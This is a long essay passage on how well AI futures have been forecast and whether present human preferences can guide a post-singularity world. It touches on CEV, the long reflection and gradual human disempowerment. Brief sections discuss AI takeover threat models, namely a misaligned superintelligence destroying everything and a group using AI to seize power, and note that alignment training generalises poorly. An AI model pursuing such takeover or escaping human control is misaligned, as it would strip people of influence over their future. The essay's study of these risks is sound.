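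Many past forecasts were too vague to score. In 1964 some forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion by then but couldn't have passed a school exam, so it's unclear whether they were right. Other forecasts were precise and quite accurate. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and one from 1972 put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million. Both were within about 4 per cent of the real figure. But forecasters seldom stated how sure they were, so it's hard to tell whether they were overconfident. Someone who is right half the time was overconfident if they claimed to be 90 per cent sure, but not if they claimed 50. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known studies ever went back to check them.

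In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons, and to have tested one, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compares the accuracy of specialists and generalists. Specialists were better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy fell faster over time on topics where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

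Some of this depended on luck. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The groups were also small, and the forecasters had to answer quickly. Tetlock and colleagues were surprised to find anything worth reporting.

The study is still some of the best evidence that expert knowledge can improve forecasts 25 years ahead. But the researchers asked about things that rarely change, to give forecasters a "sporting chance". A question qualified only if fewer than a quarter of cases changed over 25 years. A singularity might make these things change faster. A specialist who knows how long a country takes to enrich uranium knows how long it takes when people do the work, and that knowledge could quickly go out of date.

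### Novelists, an inventor and a coal enthusiast

Writers about the future have made bolder forecasts. The research group Arb scored predictions by the science-fiction authors Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, giving 0 for a clear miss, 1 for a near miss and 2 for a hit. Asimov's predictions, made 36 years ahead on average, had an average score of 0.82, according to *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Holden Karnofsky reviewed the results in 2022 and thought Asimov's record was the most impressive of the three and Heinlein's the least.

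Asimov's score of 0.82 out of 2 shouldn't be judged against coin flips, because most of these predictions weren't choices between two outcomes. Someone who picked the winner of a twenty-horse race four times in ten would be doing far better than chance, since a random guess would be right only one time in twenty. We can't say how much better than chance Asimov was without knowing how many other outcomes were possible.

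In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions for 2009 and 2019. He later judged 86 per cent of his 147 predictions for 2009 correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong rated a little over 40 per cent of the 2009 predictions true or mostly true, and only about a quarter of those for 2019. This gap between Kurzweil's ratings and the volunteers' is a good reason to have forecasts judged by someone other than the forecaster.

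Yet nearly every specialist failed to predict the rise of neural networks, the brain-inspired programs behind today's AI, and Aaronson's *On being wrong about AI* lists Kurzweil among the few people who did. Aaronson had discounted him at the time because he also gave absurdly precise dates, such as a singularity around 2045. Even in hindsight, Aaronson knows of no principle that should have led him to predict what happened. A forecaster can be badly wrong about gadgets and right about the most important development, but a simple count of correct predictions gives both the same weight.

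Kurzweil forecast by extending a curve, which is an old method. The American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, worked out a general law of acceleration, and later applied it to thought. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, report that in 1909 he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They argue that people who disagree about AI's future disagree mostly about how history works and much less about the technology. Adams is a good example, because his coal figures were fine but he was wrong to believe that thought would follow them.

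### The year 2026, imagined in 2021

The best-known success in AI forecasting is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a story for each year, treating his guesses about one year as fact when he wrote the next. Collier (2026) discussed the essay with him in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

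He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves before answering, and then to work in groups that check one another's output. All of this happened at roughly the times he gave. He predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He also expected AI companies to earn back the cost of training their models by 2023, a prediction few people were making in 2021.

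He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for people with different politics. He now thinks he was mostly wrong about both, though he says nobody outside the companies and bot farms can measure the propaganda well. He also thought new factories would end the computer chip shortage in 2024. He predicted some other events correctly but got their timing wrong. *Introducing AI 2027* notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, while he had predicted mid-2024.

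*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* marks 35 of Kokotajlo's claims about 2022 to 2024. The reviewer, working largely by intuition in about an hour, judged 19 fully right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The fully right claims were 7 of 9 for 2022, 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Kokotajlo's average on Arb's scale was about 1.4, far above Asimov's, but Asimov was looking decades ahead and Kokotajlo at most three years. If accuracy drops this much between the first year and the third, forecasts made thirty years ahead may not be worth much.

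Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters like Kokotajlo did well because, until recently, what mattered most about AI was technical. They could extend a straight line on a graph and take the result seriously even when it sounded like science fiction. They have no such line for predicting whether voters will turn against AI, or whether China and the United States will negotiate. The technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, were roughly on track, but its political forecasts were weaker. In the scenario, China centralises its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but Chinese companies were still competing with one another in December.

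Even the technical part of AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the quantities they could measure had grown at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July. At that pace, a development predicted to take twelve months would take sixteen.

### Forecasters who expected too little

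Most other forecasters of AI have erred in the opposite direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at two influential models, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, which used the growth in AI's computing power to estimate when AI would match people. Both were nearly right about how much companies would spend. But they assumed that better methods would make computing power go 30 per cent further each year, and the real figure was about 200 per cent, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Compounded over five years, 200 per cent annual growth multiplies efficiency by 243, compared with about 4 for 30 per cent growth.

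In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, counts this among their failures. A single failure proves little, because events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen, but he says that forecasters have underestimated AI every year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) recounts a more everyday case, an expectation that AI would probably not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. By June, Anthropic's Fable had finished one of the games in about fifty hours.

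Katja Grace's 2016 survey asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the answers with events and found them "just right" overall. Some milestones came earlier than predicted and others later, so the forecasts were good on the whole but not much help to anyone who needed to know about one milestone in particular.

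### Twenty-four years or four

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). Its question about dates defined AGI as a system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

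The median expert thought there was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If they did, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of it falling before 2039 and a 25 per cent chance after 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The same panel had become more impressed with AI in general. Experts now gave it a 35 per cent chance of mattering at least as much as agriculture by 2040. The average rating rose more among superforecasters than among experts, and hardly at all among the public. The panel also predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete four times out of five by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. The experts' forecast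 therefore looks too low, which is a reason for some caution about the panel's predictions for 2050.

People who build AI expect more of it than the public does. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and American adults much the same questions. Among staff, 91 per cent thought AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half the staff thought AI could do at least 80 per cent of their present job by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, adds that the survey took place in August and covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median American's beliefs implied growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, compared with 17.1 per cent for the median employee's.

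Anthropic's staff and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered different questions, so these figures don't measure how far the two groups disagree. Someone could, without contradiction, expect a brilliant discovery in 2030 and a machine that beats good professionals at every desk job in 2050. Still, people who expect to hand over most of their own work within four years presumably don't think other desk jobs will stay beyond AI for another twenty. Anthropic's staff see new systems before anyone else does. They also chose to work at an AI company, which people who expect little of AI seldom do, and much of their work is programming, which AI does unusually well.

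The claim about generations depends heavily on when the transition comes. If it comes in 2030, someone who is 17 today will be 21 and someone who is 70 will be 74. If it comes in 2050, the younger person will be 41 and the older one will probably have died before reaching 94. On the panel's dates, most of today's old people will not live to see the transition, so the comparison doesn't apply to them.

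Estimates of the date can also move quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median estimate of when AI companies would rather lose all their human programmers than their AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Updating a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but a student who has picked a three-year degree to fit the old date can't switch degrees every quarter. *The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting*, discussing the early results of a forecasting tournament, suggests that the long-range answers read more like an opinion poll than predictions.

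### What no one has a record in

All these successes and failures come from forecasts of how large the models would be, what they could do, and when, in the approach to a singularity. Nobody has a record of forecasting what comes after one. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions stopped at 2026, though Manuel, in *AI 2027*, quotes him as saying that he had meant to continue them "all the way to AGI and beyond".

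There are good reasons not to assume his record will carry over. He told Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the earlier essay but more technological changes, including an intelligence explosion, so it may well be harder to get right. Also, an ordinary person would mostly want to know who owns things in the later world, who gives the orders and what people do all day. Those are questions about politics and culture, where even his short-range forecasts did badly.

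Practice won't help much either. Weather forecasters improve because they find out every morning whether they were right, but someone who forecasts life after a singularity will find out only once, too late to make better forecasts.

A commenter quoted in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project* nevertheless thinks that people put far too much effort into predicting dates. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, it would have been more useful to ask what it would look like and which industries would benefit first than to ask when it would begin. A weaver choosing a trade for his son in 1770, for example, would have gained more from knowing that machines would transform textiles long before carpentry than from knowing the year. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's example that nobody at the time could usefully have predicted electricity, because the weaver's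 forecast concerns an early stage of the change and electricity belongs to a later one.

AI might improve forecasting. Alexander writes that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But anyone who wants to influence the future needs *conditional* forecasts, which predict what will happen if they take a particular action, and these are more difficult. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

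Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that a recession tends to follow when the opposition wins. The opposition's policies may cause recessions, or voters may already have felt one coming and thrown the government out. The institute is studying whether AI can tell the difference by having it forecast games of *Freeciv*, in which the player builds a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and watch what happens. The experiment is clever, but researchers couldn't replay a singularity this way, and these forecasters have repeatedly fallen short on AI progress.

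### Plans with an expiry date

Animal advocates have had to decide how to spend money in light of all this. In 2026 one of them told the others that only two futures were plausible, one in which AI progress slows down and one in which superintelligence makes the world radically weird. On this view, AI won't transform technology while factory farms carry on with the same laws and lobbyists.

Many of the movement's plans assume this. Some groups want to have campaigners and policy experts ready for when AI makes meat grown from cells cheap. Others run workshops to teach charity staff to use AI. The critic answered that a machine able to do any human job would also be better at campaigning and policy, and that the smarter AI becomes, the less anyone needs a workshop to use it. Such plans would be useful only until the transition. The critic proposed work that might last longer, such as finding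 out whether a superintelligence that was good to people would also be good to animals, and thought the best option might be to campaign for a pause in AI development.

One reply accepted that the future could be very weird but doubted that this should change much about how advocates use their resources. The critic partly agreed, because anyone who thinks superintelligence is far away, or too unpredictable to plan for, has good reason to keep working to improve today's farms. A hen that leaves its cage in 2027 has a better year whatever happens in 2035. This work is like nursing in the earlier example because it does good in both futures, so advocates should switch to a speculative plan only if it is clearly better.

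Another suggestion was that a superintelligence with good values would care about animals without any help from advocates. The critic replied that even if this were 90 per cent likely, raising the probability to 91 per cent could be worth the money. That is true, given how many animals might be involved, but someone has to know which actions would raise the probability and which would lower it, and complex cluelessness makes that hard. For example, a campaign that made animal welfare look like one party's cause might lower it.

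If AI will soon be a better strategist than any person, it makes sense to leave many hard questions for it to answer. Nobody needs to decide in 2026 how to divide up a galaxy fairly, and a good AI adviser in 2040 might settle in a week a question that would take today's philosophers a lifetime. The critic similarly said that it was close to impossible to work out beforehand how advocates should act after the transition.

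MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that people can put off many problems in this way, but not all of them, because some will arrive before trustworthy advice does. An AI that can help to design a new weapon might come years before one that can tell governments how to control it, and if a century's worth of such problems arrived in a decade, there would be little time to wait. Some decisions are also hard to reverse. If a small group used AI to seize power, later systems would be advising that group, and might help it stay in power. People also have to decide which AI to trust before they ask for its advice.

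This argument depends less on forecasting than it may seem to. We can see that letting one company command an army of machines would be risky without being able to describe life in 2060. Ignorance of the future even makes some agreements easier to reach. While governments can't tell which of them will lead in AI, they all have a reason to promise that the leader will share the gains. Once one of them pulls ahead, it will have much less reason to make that promise.

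## Whether present preferences can guide the far future

Governments that promise to share the gains from AI assume that people in the later world will want roughly what people want now. To steer towards a good future, people need some idea of what is coming and of what would be good, and they can only judge what would be good by their present preferences. If the later world is alien in the sense of unwelcome, something might be wrong with that world, or people today might just be bad judges of it. People today may also disagree about which of their preferences should decide, or find that they can't pass any of them on.

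### Choosing to become someone else

In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) uses a story about vampires to introduce choices that change the person who makes them. In the story, Dracula comes to you at midnight, offers to make you a vampire, and gives you only a few moments to decide. Everyone who has accepted is delighted. One friend admits that he used to find the thought of drinking blood disgusting, but says you have to become a vampire to understand why it is worth it.

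Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone something they could learn only by having that experience and also changes what they most care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first condition with durian fruit, whose taste nobody can learn from a description. Having a child, emigrating and joining the army can all meet both conditions.

People usually make a big decision by imagining what each option would be like and comparing them. Paul argues that they can't do this with a transformative experience, because they don't know what the new life would be like and living it would change the preferences they are using to compare.

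Suppose a grandmother could move her mind onto a computer. She now rates life on a computer at 2 out of 10 and life with her garden at 7, but after the move she would rate them at 9 and 1. She should refuse if she goes by her present ratings but accept if she goes by her later ones. The fact that she would then have tried both lives is not enough reason to trust the later ratings, because the move itself could change what she values, just as a drug could make everyone who took it love staring at a wall.

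Paul suggests asking instead whether you want to discover who you would become. That helps someone who is free to decline, but a singularity might not offer anyone the choice, or even a moment of decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives love as an example of a gradual change. Smiling at a new acquaintance doesn't transform anyone, and neither does having coffee with them. A slow transition might change people in the same way.

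Paul's argument applies to choices that depend on what it would be like to live a particular life. Much of what people want for the far future doesn't depend on that. Someone can want slavery never to return without being able to imagine an ordinary day in 2500.

### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people of all ages think they have changed a lot but will change little from now on. A seventy-year-old may therefore expect her present preferences to last, even though she has probably been through several transformative experiences.

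In the first of their studies, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire, then filled it in again, either as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. The psychologists compared people ten years apart in age, for example by comparing how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds remembered changing since 30. The younger group typically expected less change than the older group remembered. The same was true when the psychologists asked 2,717 other people about their values, and 7,130 more about their best friend and their favourite food, music, hobby and kind of holiday.

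In a final study, some people named their favourite band and said how much they would pay now to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years ago and said how much they would pay to see it next week. The first group was willing to overpay, because they expected their present taste to last.

Christian Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the research relied on people's memories of themselves, and that the older groups may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to check this with a survey that tested the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 would mean that nobody had changed, the survey's result was 0.52. In the psychologists' own study, the figure was 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for expected change. So people seem to remember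 about the right amount of change and expect too little. But the survey used different people and a different questionnaire, so the close match may be partly luck.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made another objection, which Berreby reported on Big Think. Suppose each of your five favourite things has a 40 per cent chance of changing within ten years. Your best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so you answer "the same" five times. Yet you should expect two of the five to change, and the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. This is a serious problem for the study of favourites, but less of a problem for a follow-up in which 1,163 people said how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They too expected less change than people ten years older remembered.

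For some traits, expecting no change is accurate. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* reports that adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open to new experiences but did not expect to become more so. Earlier research suggests that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. The size of the illusion may also depend on culture, since *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* reports that cultures differ in how much change people remember and expect.

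Better evidence on actual change came in July 2026 from *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, by Wright, Krämer and colleagues. The researchers asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents rated the five main personality traits as changing less than nearly everything else. But in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, personality changed on average about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. The respondents were judging people in general, so this doesn't directly show that individuals misjudge their own futures, but it supports the main idea without relying on anyone's memory.

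These results are slightly at odds with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that most changes in adults' opinions are temporary. But their surveys covered only four years, and a drift too slow to notice in that time could be large over forty.

In the 2013 research, older people both remembered and expected less change than younger people. So a seventeen-year-old's present preferences are probably a worse guide to what she will want in ten years than a seventy-year-old's are. The seventeen-year-old's preferences are also more likely to have to last through a transition.

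### Lives that nobody can assess in advance

In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) argues that nobody can judge posthuman lives before there are any. He treats humanity as a network that includes people, languages, cities, farm animals and even toothbrushes, all of which depend on the network and help it work. Posthumans would descend from some part of this network, but technology would have altered them so much that they could survive and reproduce outside it. A chatbot doesn't qualify, because it needs people to build, power and repair the machines it runs on.

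This definition leaves open what posthumans would be like. They might be wiser than people, or they might have no sense of self and so no life that could go better or worse for them. Roden thinks nobody could predict this from the technology that produced them, much as nobody could have predicted jazz by examining the first piano, so people could find out only by letting the process run.

He calls the resulting difficulty the *posthuman impasse*. If our technology might lead to posthumans, it would be irresponsible not to consider whether that would be good, but we can't judge that before they exist. Since we could assess posthumans once they existed, and we have an interest in assessing them, he concludes that we have an interest in creating or becoming them.

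Roden rejects the argument that it would be safer to avoid a technology because its long-term effects are uncertain. He argues that a rule against anything with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost every decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A milder rule would require some evidence of harm, but he argues that there would be no such evidence until the technology was nearly ready. A review of his later book, *Posthuman Life*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews compares this to realizing that one has crossed a bridge only after reaching the far side.

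Roden is right that warnings may come late, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because an assessment is useful only to someone who can still act on it. A person who eats an unknown mushroom to find out whether it is poisonous may learn the answer too late. Posthumans would by definition no longer need us, so by the time we discovered that they were dreadful, we might have no way to stop them. His argument works better for small steps that people could reverse. He allows for something like this when he says that the split might happen gradually, and that some minds might be able to think in both human and posthuman ways and interpret between them.

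People can also rule out some futures even if they can't rank the rest. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a man named Fred comes from an island where nobody has heard of AI. He doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he wouldn't want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

### What people would want if they knew more

If present preferences are unreliable, perhaps better-informed ones could replace them. Philosophers use the term *idealised preferences* for what people would want if they knew more and reflected longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed using such preferences to direct a superintelligence.

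In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't given him what he wanted. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to make the same kind of correction for everyone, on much harder questions. The procedure runs roughly like this:

1. The AI starts with everybody now alive. The programmers' wishes count no more than anyone else's.
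2. It predicts what each person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they wish to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, the AI leaves the murder out.
3. It predicts how people would influence one another if they "had grown up farther together".
4. It estimates how far it can trust each prediction. Yudkowsky named three problems: *spread*, when a person might end up wanting any of several things; *muddle*, when their wishes contradict one another; and *distance*, when they could not easily understand why they would come to want something.
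5. It acts where people's predicted wishes strongly agree, and leaves matters open where they don't.

The fifth step takes into account how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people share it, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also thought that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If there were an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it, but not to make people eat it now.

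He meant all this as a starting point. Once the AI had worked out what humanity wanted, it might replace the procedure, or shut itself down if people would prefer that.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems with the procedure: it would be extremely hard to carry out, and people's values might not converge. It adds that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer argues that even a superintelligence willing to obey us would be hard to instruct sensibly. Ants who could give people orders might have firm views about sugar but none about interest rates. Yudkowsky's plan avoids some of this difficulty, because the AI would work out what people would say about such unfamiliar questions if they were better informed. But the further its answers went beyond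 what people now understand, the harder it would be for them to check those answers.

Yudkowsky was sure that something in even the best future would horrify us, precisely because things would have improved. He imagined Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would have been glad that slavery was gone, but even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he also asked whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

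If Yudkowsky is right, people could dislike a later world at first sight even though they would choose it after enough thought. First impressions probably wouldn't differ much between generations. A seventeen-year-old in 1800 might have been a little less shocked by the year 2000 than a seventy-year-old, but both would have faced two centuries of change.

### Reflecting for a very long time

The philosopher Toby Ord would rather have people do the thinking themselves. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take its time working out what is worth doing with the future before doing anything irreversible. He called this the *long reflection*. MacAskill supports a similar idea in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Even ten thousand years of reflection would take up only 0.001 per cent of a future lasting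 a billion years.

A long reflection has an advantage over Yudkowsky's procedure because it doesn't require trusting a machine's prediction of what people would conclude. But someone would have to stop impatient people from settling distant stars or redesigning their children's minds in the meantime. Anyone with the power to do that for ten thousand years could probably also make sure that the reflection reached the answer they preferred. Unless medicine cured ageing, hardly anyone alive today would live past the reflection's first century.

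Both plans work best if thinking longer brings people closer together. It might not. Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, are deciding how much of the far future should go to minds that live on computers. They use a scale from 0 (none of it) to 10 (all of it), and both start at 5. There are two arguments to consider:

- *Argument A* is that a mind on a computer can enjoy its life as much as anyone, and there could be vastly more such minds. It supports a score of 9.
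- *Argument B* is that people who already exist have a claim on the future that minds nobody has yet created do not. It supports a score of 1.

Ana and Ben follow the same rule. If an argument's conclusion is within five points of their present view, they take it seriously and move halfway towards it. If it is further away, they find it absurd and stay where they are.

Ana hears argument A first and moves from 5 to 7. Argument B is now six points away from her view, so she dismisses it. Ben hears B first and moves from 5 to 3, which leaves A six points away from his view. Two more people, Carl and Dina, start from different views.

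| Person | Starting view | Order of arguments | After hearing both once | After hearing both twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | A, then B | 7 | 8 |
| Ben | 5 | B, then A | 3 | 2 |
| Carl | 3 | A, then B | 2 | 1.5 |
| Dina | 7 | B, then A | 8 | 8.5 |

Ana and Ben start with the same opinion, hear the same arguments and follow the same rule, yet end up six points apart. Going over the arguments again widens the gap. Carl and Dina each hear the unfavourable argument first, but this makes no difference because their opinions start too far from that argument for them to take it seriously.

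An ideal thinker presumably wouldn't dismiss an argument just because its conclusion was far from her own view. If Ana and Ben gave equal weight to their starting view and to each argument, they would both finish at (5 + 9 + 1)/3 = 5, whatever order they heard the arguments in. But somebody would have to choose that rule and decide which arguments to include. Counting two versions of A, for example, would raise the average to 6.

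Yudkowsky proposes that the AI extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. This doesn't solve the problem, because people may also disagree about how to reflect. He accepted that different starting rules might lead to different stable results, and didn't much mind as long as each was a nice place to live. That is a fair answer if people would be content in the worlds others end up wanting, but less comforting if some would find those worlds disastrous.

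### Strange in the right way

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks the best possible future would look unrecognisably alien. He hopes people will make friends with new kinds of minds, and that their descendants will have values that would astonish him. But he expects anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's to accidentally turn everything within reach into a wasteland.

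These views are consistent because Soares thinks very few goals lead to a wonderful future. A superintelligence whose goal was to make as many tiny molecular squiggles as possible would create a very strange universe with nobody in it to enjoy it. In his view, a good future would grow out of things people already care about, such as friendship, beauty and adventure, even if those things developed in ways nobody now would recognise. He wants human values to mature rather than stay fixed. He thinks people helped by a friendly superintelligence would do far better than people without one, and he guesses, much less confidently, that a random alien species would do worse than either.

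The opposing view is that later minds owe ours nothing. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't permanently set everyone's values, so perhaps we shouldn't set the values of those who come after us. Hanson relies on this comparison when he argues for letting values drift.

Joe Carlsmith points out that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If people accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered. Our successors' approval is therefore weak evidence that we chose well.

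The opposing view is right that nobody can owe anything under an agreement made before they existed, but Soares's argument doesn't require later minds to owe us anything. People deciding which minds to build need some reason to prefer one kind to another, and they can only use reasons they find convincing. Even someone who decides to leave everything to the machines has to think the machines' freedom is worth having, which is also a human value, and one that not all humans share.

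### Teaching values to machines

Knowing which values to pass on helps only if the machines learn them. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, which Anthropic published in May, Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of its model Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut misbehaviour to about zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas, although giving advice is a very different task. Training on documents that explain how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AI systems that behave well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the model's score on that test, but the model did no better in separate checks.

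This is encouraging, because it suggests that a model can learn something broader than a list of right answers, just as a pupil who understands why seven eights are fifty-six can also work out seven nines. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside the company's models, has written that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

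A superintelligence would face situations much further from its training than any test used so far. It might also have to pass its values on to the systems it designed, which would then pass them on to their successors. Children, too, often learn their parents' rules without the reasons for them, but they live among thousands of other people who can correct them.

### Losing influence without a failure

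People might lose their influence over the future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People influence the economy, culture and government partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need them. A company that treats its staff badly may lose them, and a government that relies on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its people healthy, educated and in work.

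If AI takes over the work, those reasons weaken. Suppose taxes on wages supply £60 of every £100 a government collects, and AI reduces this to £5. The government could then lose nearly all its workers' goodwill at little cost to its budget. Companies would no longer need human staff either, and AI systems might produce most of the films, news and advice that shape what people want. These changes could happen without anyone breaking a law or losing control of a machine, and each would make the others harder to resist, because wealthy companies can influence governments and a largely machine-made culture might persuade people that nothing was wrong.

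Pensioners show that a group can keep its influence long after the economy has stopped needing its labour. Most of them no longer work, yet governments in many rich countries treat them well. They vote, and younger people support their pensions partly because they expect to be old one day. But AI systems would not have that reason to support humans, because they will not later become human, and pensioners' votes count because other people still run the government that counts them.

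AI systems might also help people notice the problem. A loyal AI adviser could warn a voter that a new law would leave her with less say. That would be enough only if voters acted on the warning while they still had the power to.

### Whether the generations want different enough things

Disagreements between old and young would hardly matter if a superintelligence cared about neither group, or if people gradually lost their influence and nobody acted on either generation's wishes. In both cases the later world would probably be about equally unwelcome to everyone alive today, so old and young share an interest in avoiding it.

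The disagreement could matter a great deal if people stayed in charge. Suppose a grandmother and her grandson follow the same rule as Ana and Ben, with her starting at 3.9 and him at 4.1. Both hear argument A first. It is just over five points from her view, so she dismisses it, and argument B then moves her down to 2.45. Argument A is just under five points from his view, so he moves up to 6.55 and then dismisses B. The gap between them has grown from 0.2 to 4.1. The generations also tend to meet arguments in different orders. A boy who has talked to machines since he was five may find the case for their rights natural long before he hears the case against, while his grandmother may have spent sixty years assuming that only living things can matter.

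If reflection led people to similar preferences, it wouldn't matter much whose preferences the AI started with. So disagreement between generations matters most if humans keep control but still want different things after longer reflection. Even then, they might agree about what to prevent, since a grandmother and grandson who want very different futures may dread most of the same ones. Yudkowsky's rule that it should take less agreement to stop something than to start it would make it easier to act on those shared objections.

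People would find it harder to agree on how long to wait. Suppose a ten-year pause in AI development made a good outcome more likely but delayed a cure for ageing by ten years. A seventeen-year-old would still be young when the cure came, but a seventy-year-old might not live to see it. The older person would therefore be giving up much more for a future they both wanted.
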